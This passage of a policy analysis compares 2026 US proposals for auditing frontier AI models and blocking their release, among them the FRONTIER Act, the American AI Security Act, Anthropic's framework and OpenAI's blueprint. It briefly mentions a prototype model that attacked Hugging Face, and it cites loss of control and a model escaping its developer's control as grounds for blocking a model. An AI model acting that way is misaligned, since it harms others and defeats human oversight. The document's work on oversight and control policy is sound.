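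Defenders can reply that the prospect of an audit changes behaviour beforehand. Employees who know that an outsider will read the test records have a reason not to skip tests. The Illinois fines are too small to deter a large developer much, so the deterrent would have to come mainly from customers, insurers and lawsuits, whose pressure is weakest for the risk of mass casualties.

A state that requires yearly audits could make them a condition of releasing models. New York City's hiring law already allows the use of a hiring tool only if it was audited within the past year. Illinois could similarly let a developer release models only if its last audit was less than a year old and it had corrected any serious failure the auditor found. Developers that met these conditions could release models without waiting for a new audit each time. The rule would still miss dangers specific to a new model,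 which only tests of that model can reveal. Congress could also override the rule, although Lau and colleagues relay a report that the latest version of the federal FRONTIER Act would displace only state laws that are less strict.

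## The 2026 federal proposals and who could block a model

No bill to regulate frontier models had passed Congress by December 2026, though legislators, AI companies and a think tank had proposed at least seven plans during the year. Three would require developers to wait for a review before releasing a new model, and two of those would let them release it if the reviewers were late. Most of the others would let developers release models without waiting but give the government some power to stop a model it found dangerous.

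### Plans for a review before release

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, comes closest to a federal deployment gate. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification. The developer would also provide information about the model's training, safety tests and planned use. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so the agency would have something close to a veto if it finished its review on time.

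OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for Congress, would have CAISI test the most capable models before public release, once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision and publish the findings and its response to them. Khan (2026), in an identically titled review for the Institute for Security and Technology, concluded that this is "not really a gate". The remaining pressures on the developer are bad publicity beforehand and liability afterwards, and she noted that neither can undo a catastrophe. The blueprint does contain one narrow gate, which would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that lack a recognised safety evaluation.

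The think tank Third Way wants a stricter rule. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that a model that fails a mandatory review "should not be allowed to be released to the public". He would let either CAISI or licensed private verifiers do the review, and would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. He also wants every decision to block or release a model to be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible.

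### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of nearly 270 pages in June. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. The bill they introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is narrower and has no section funding CAISI.

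The bill would place more duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations would have to publish a report on it before or at release. A developer that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years would also have to follow a published safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it did. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough for both internal use and released models, and report at least every six months. Because the auditor and verifier requirements depend on revenue as well as spending, a laboratory that had spent $20 billion but had no revenue would need neither.

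The verifier judges whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This standard could be quite lenient. On a simple calculation, a model that would bring $12 billion of benefits passes even if it has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, because the expected damage is $10 billion.

A developer that skipped its audit could pay up to $1 million for each day of the violation, or $365 million over a year. Illinois caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million in total. But a company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in $365 million in about two days, and the model would stay on sale. The attorney general could ask a court to order compliance, which would presumably mean hiring an auditor. A shortage of verifiers would postpone the larger duty, which is due a year after Commerce first licenses a verifier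 with room for clients.

Blocking a model would require an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. Within 10 days of receiving it, the developer could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to disclose the evidence and show that it was adequate. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding.

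The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop development and internal use as well as release, so an order could have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The prison term would probably be the stronger deterrent, since a company with $65 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $178 million a day.

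Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. A verifier that found an imminent danger would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but by then the model might already be on sale.

### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Khan described Amodei's June proposal as an FAA-style testing regime in which the government could block or reverse a release. Under the framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside Amodei's essay, the developer would test its models, an outsider would review its work, and the government would step in if something had gone wrong. Unlike the FAA's rules for new airliners, the framework would not require an official to approve a model before release.

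The framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make those three dangers worse. A developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, and a system card when it released a model significantly more capable or less protected than its predecessors. It would also have to engage a qualified independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would read the unredacted report, use the developer's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish its own view of the report, and could say almost anything that didn't reveal confidential information.

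Anthropic suggests that a government agency could then look for four violations:

- The developer did not complete and publish the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not disinterested.
- The evaluator had too little time or access for a sound evaluation.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that a deployed model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

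The first three violations are audit gaps, and the agency could act on them without showing that any model was dangerous. It could fine the developer or bar the developer from releasing more covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

Suppose a company launches a model in March and gives its evaluator one week and no access to the safeguards. In May the agency finds that this was too little. The March model stays on sale, but the company can't launch its successor in June unless an evaluator has completed an adequate evaluation by then. A company whose rivals are a few weeks behind would probably fear that delay more than a fine.

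This design also makes evidence easier to gather, because contracts and access logs show how long an evaluator worked and what it saw. But the law would need to define "sufficient" time, and a developer that couldn't find a qualified evaluator might violate it through no fault of its own. Anthropic concedes that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist. It suggests pooled funding, licensing and the random assignment of highly rated evaluators, and would eventually let a government agency conduct evaluations itself.

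Anthropic firmly recommends only the civil penalties for missing evaluations and presents the power to bar further releases as one option. Its suggested safeguards against abuse include requiring the agency to sue instead of imposing remedies itself, and forbidding it to act on its own assessment of a model's risk.

By early November Anthropic had privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would still require outside evaluators to review developers regularly, but would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking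 a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend it.

Under the draft as reported, a gap in auditing would never be enough to stop a release. If the company in the example gave its evaluator one week, Commerce would still need evidence that the next model was likely to cause a disaster soon, and a poor evaluation fails to produce such evidence. The draft also does not include automated research among the grounds for blocking a model.

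The recall of Fable 5 may explain some of this change. Anthropic published the framework on 10 June, and two days later Commerce, without holding a hearing, made the company withdraw two models. A law that required a judge's order would have prevented that. But the framework had already listed court enforcement as an option, and Anthropic is not known to have given the recall as its reason for the change.

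### What would happen to state laws

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block models judged unsafe, and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text or settled who would run the tests.

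| Proposal | Coverage | Tester or auditor | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Models above 10^26 calculations, with audits for bigger developers | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Overrides rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| American AI Security Act | Powerful models, under rules set by Commerce | NSA | Not reported |
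| Senate draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Undecided | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's framework | Developers of models above 10^25 calculations with over $500m in AI revenue or $1bn in yearly AI research spending | Independent evaluators, perhaps a government agency later | Limited override, only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The most powerful frontier models | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Overrides some rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
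| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable models | CAISI, plus yearly private audits | Overrides frontier safety laws |
| Third Way's memo | Frontier models, by training volume and capability | CAISI or licensed verifiers | Not addressed |

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* gives the main argument for a single national regime, which is that testing the most advanced models takes expertise and resources that no state can fully match. That is a good reason for federal testing, but a weaker reason to cancel a state's audit requirement, which takes no resources away from federal testers.

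Khan worries that developers could face no working rules at all if Congress overrides the state laws before federal testing methods exist. The FRONTIER Act as introduced runs this risk because it sets no later start date for the override but gives developers a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. If courts read the override as covering existing laws, California's disclosure rules could lapse a year before their federal replacement took effect. The bill would also stop states from requiring an audit before release. The earlier June draft limited its override to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

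### A review unfinished on day 60

Suppose reviewers have had a developer's new model for 60 days. They have found nothing alarming but have completed only half of their tests, and the developer wants to launch the next morning.

| Proposal | Who could block the model | What they would have to show | Position on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA, through its recommendations | Not reported | The developer may release |
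| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | Nothing would suffice | The developer may release without penalty if the legal deadline has passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | The developer could have released on day 1 |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, perhaps through a court | One of the four violations | The developer may release this model, but an overdue evaluation could block the next |
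| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk above the set harm levels | The developer may release |
| Senate draft | The government, subject to challenge in court | That the model is unsafe, in terms still undecided | Unknown |
| Third Way's memo | CAISI or a verifier | That the model failed its review | The model waits, but the memo sets no deadline |

Gottheimer's bill resembles the drug law of 1938, which also allowed sale if the government hadn't objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market under that rule by repeatedly telling the maker that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* mentions only one 30-day extension in the bill. If the NSA couldn't pause the deadline when a developer withheld information,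 a developer could benefit from answering the agency's questions slowly.

The expiry rule matters most when the reviewing agency is short of staff. Suppose developers submit 48 models a year and the agency can properly review 24. If models are released automatically when the deadline passes, half of them reach the public without a full review. If they stay blocked until the agency finishes, the backlog grows by 24 models a year, and a developer that submits a model at the end of the first year waits about another year. Automatic release also gives developers a reason to submit several models at once, since a busier agency is less likely to finish on time.

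Khan objected that OpenAI's rule "inverts the usual precautionary logic", because the model ships when the regulator is too busy. She proposed either funding the agency enough to keep up or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. An extension would help if one difficult model needed more testing, but it wouldn't clear a permanent backlog, while more funding might. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year, more than the $10 million reported elsewhere, and wants at least $100 million.

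### Whether a gate would favour large developers

Critics suspect AI companies ask for rules that their smaller competitors can't afford. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made a similar complaint about Amodei that June, and said safe AI should be developed in the open: "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe."

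The usual reply is that the proposals cover only companies with large revenues or budgets. The smallest developer that needed an audit under the FRONTIER Act would have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so a $1 million audit would be at most 0.1 percent of that spending. Khan still calls OpenAI's audit and testing requirements a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier. Delay is probably a bigger burden than the fee, because a company with several products can withstand a two-month wait more easily than one with a single product and dwindling cash. A queue that gave no priority to big companies would help, as would having the government pay for the review.

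Large companies could also gain influence by helping to write the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers and others to develop ways of measuring AI's progress in improving itself. Khan warned that a neutral law becomes, in effect, an industry regime if it relies on benchmarks written by the industry. She accepts that the government needs the companies' expertise, but wants the methods to be published and independently validated, with the public body making the final decision on them. She counts only about five frontier laboratories, so she thinks government testers might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent than a private auditing industry.

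Huang made his remark about dark rooms in defense of open development, but it also supports outside audits. Brundage and colleagues want such audits but don't make release depend on them. Sexton suggests that private verifiers could govern releases. He adopts the argument of Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, that private firms could improve safety without the United States losing its lead. Sexton also warns that verifiers paid by the laboratories might approve models without proper scrutiny.

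### Political control over releases

A government that can block a model for safety reasons can also block one to punish a company. Sexton compared the treatment of Fable 5 with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on the market although he considers it similarly capable. He asked whether officials were predisposed to punish Anthropic after its quarrel with the Pentagon. He answers this objection by arguing that the White House already has an informal veto, which a law with published standards would limit.

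The FRONTIER Act would require officials to give written reasons and notify Congress within three days. The president and other agencies could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's procedure. An administration could still avoid that procedure by citing a different reason, such as foreigners' access to the model. The company would have no general right to go to court until the Secretary issued a final order. That could be up to 45 days after the provisional order, longer than the entire 18-day recall of Fable 5.

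Anthropic's draft bill protects companies better because a judge decides before the model is blocked, but this could be too slow if an attack had already begun. The framework suggests a compromise in which the agency could act at once if danger were imminent, but its order would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. A power that can be used only on evidence of danger would still do little about an unfinished review. By contrast, a rule about missing evaluations would be fairly hard to use to punish one company, since anyone could check whether its rivals had completed theirs.

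### China and models with published weights

Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured an agency to license the most capable AI, but in May 2025 he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. OpenAI's blueprint falls between these two positions, with a compulsory test but no veto. Huang told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was "going to win the AI race", and blamed Western cynicism and the prospect of fifty sets of state rules. Representative Erin Houchin, who co-sponsored the June draft, also warned against regulating "ourselves into falling behind China", according to FedScoop. She was objecting to the patchwork of state laws, so her argument supports a single federal rule but has little bearing on whether that rule should include a gate.

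Gottheimer replied that his bill would let the country "win the race the right way". China's AI industry has grown quickly despite the country's filing requirement, though the Chinese test is easier to pass than a thorough audit.

Models with published weights are a harder problem, because if an American model is blocked, users may be able to download a foreign one. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Xiaomi reported that its leading open-weight model scored 46.3 in late September 2026 on a capability index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The other leading open-weight models also came from Chinese companies.

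If the lag is still about three months, a 60-day review would leave an American developer only about 30 days on the market before a free equivalent appeared. Even permanently blocking a dangerous model would keep its capabilities out of circulation for only about three months. That could be enough time for software companies to fix the flaws the model had found, particularly if defenders got access first, as Sexton proposes.

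American open-weight models are easier to cover. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing weights as a deployment, and its emergency orders could extend to modified copies. But an order can't recall weights that are already public, and the bill, unlike Gottheimer's, wouldn't require a check before release. Gottheimer has also introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices but leave private users free to download them.

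### Delayed benefits and the case against licensing

Sexton accepts that government reviewers can be far too slow. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia began using it. He suggests private verifiers as a possible alternative and would give trusted defenders early access, but he sets no deadline for reviews. Amodei thinks some delay would itself be useful. He wrote in September that if slowing down allowed "even an extra year or two" for work on alignment, it could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A 60-day review of finished models wouldn't provide that extra time, because training could continue.

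The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more basic objection. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat licensing as nonproliferation, an attempt to keep a powerful technology in few hands. They argue that it will fail as the cost of building a given capability falls, and that until then it concentrates power and makes society depend on a few companies' safeguards. They also doubt that anyone can make a model safe in isolation, because the danger depends on its use. A marketer and a fraudster could ask for the same persuasive email, and the model would have no information to distinguish them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mostly on defences outside the model, such as email filters, software repairs and controls on the materials for making weapons.

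This objection is strong for fraud and other common misuse, where defences already exist and one failure is survivable. It is weaker for a new biological weapon, since vaccines and early-warning systems take years to build. Anthropic includes such defences in its framework, alongside rules for developers, and says that nobody can set them up during a crisis. A gate could provide some of the time needed to build them, but Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that it wouldn't provide much if an open-weight equivalent follows within months.

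### The White House accord and the next Congress

The only federal arrangement for auditing frontier developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence", the Associated Press reported. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it if a company releases a model without the promised audit.

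Companies might also agree to wait, but antitrust law makes such agreements risky. The *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Representative Bob Latta of Ohio offered in the U.S. House of Representatives, would exempt companies that coordinate in good faith to reduce AI security risks, including through delay. This would remove one obstacle to the industry-wide slowdown that Amodei wants, but it wouldn't require any company to join.

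The November elections improved the prospects for stricter rules. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

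Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI that helps build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of November.

With 56 senators, Democrats will still need at least four Republican votes to get the 60 required to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill and every Democrat voted to override him, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 more votes in the House.
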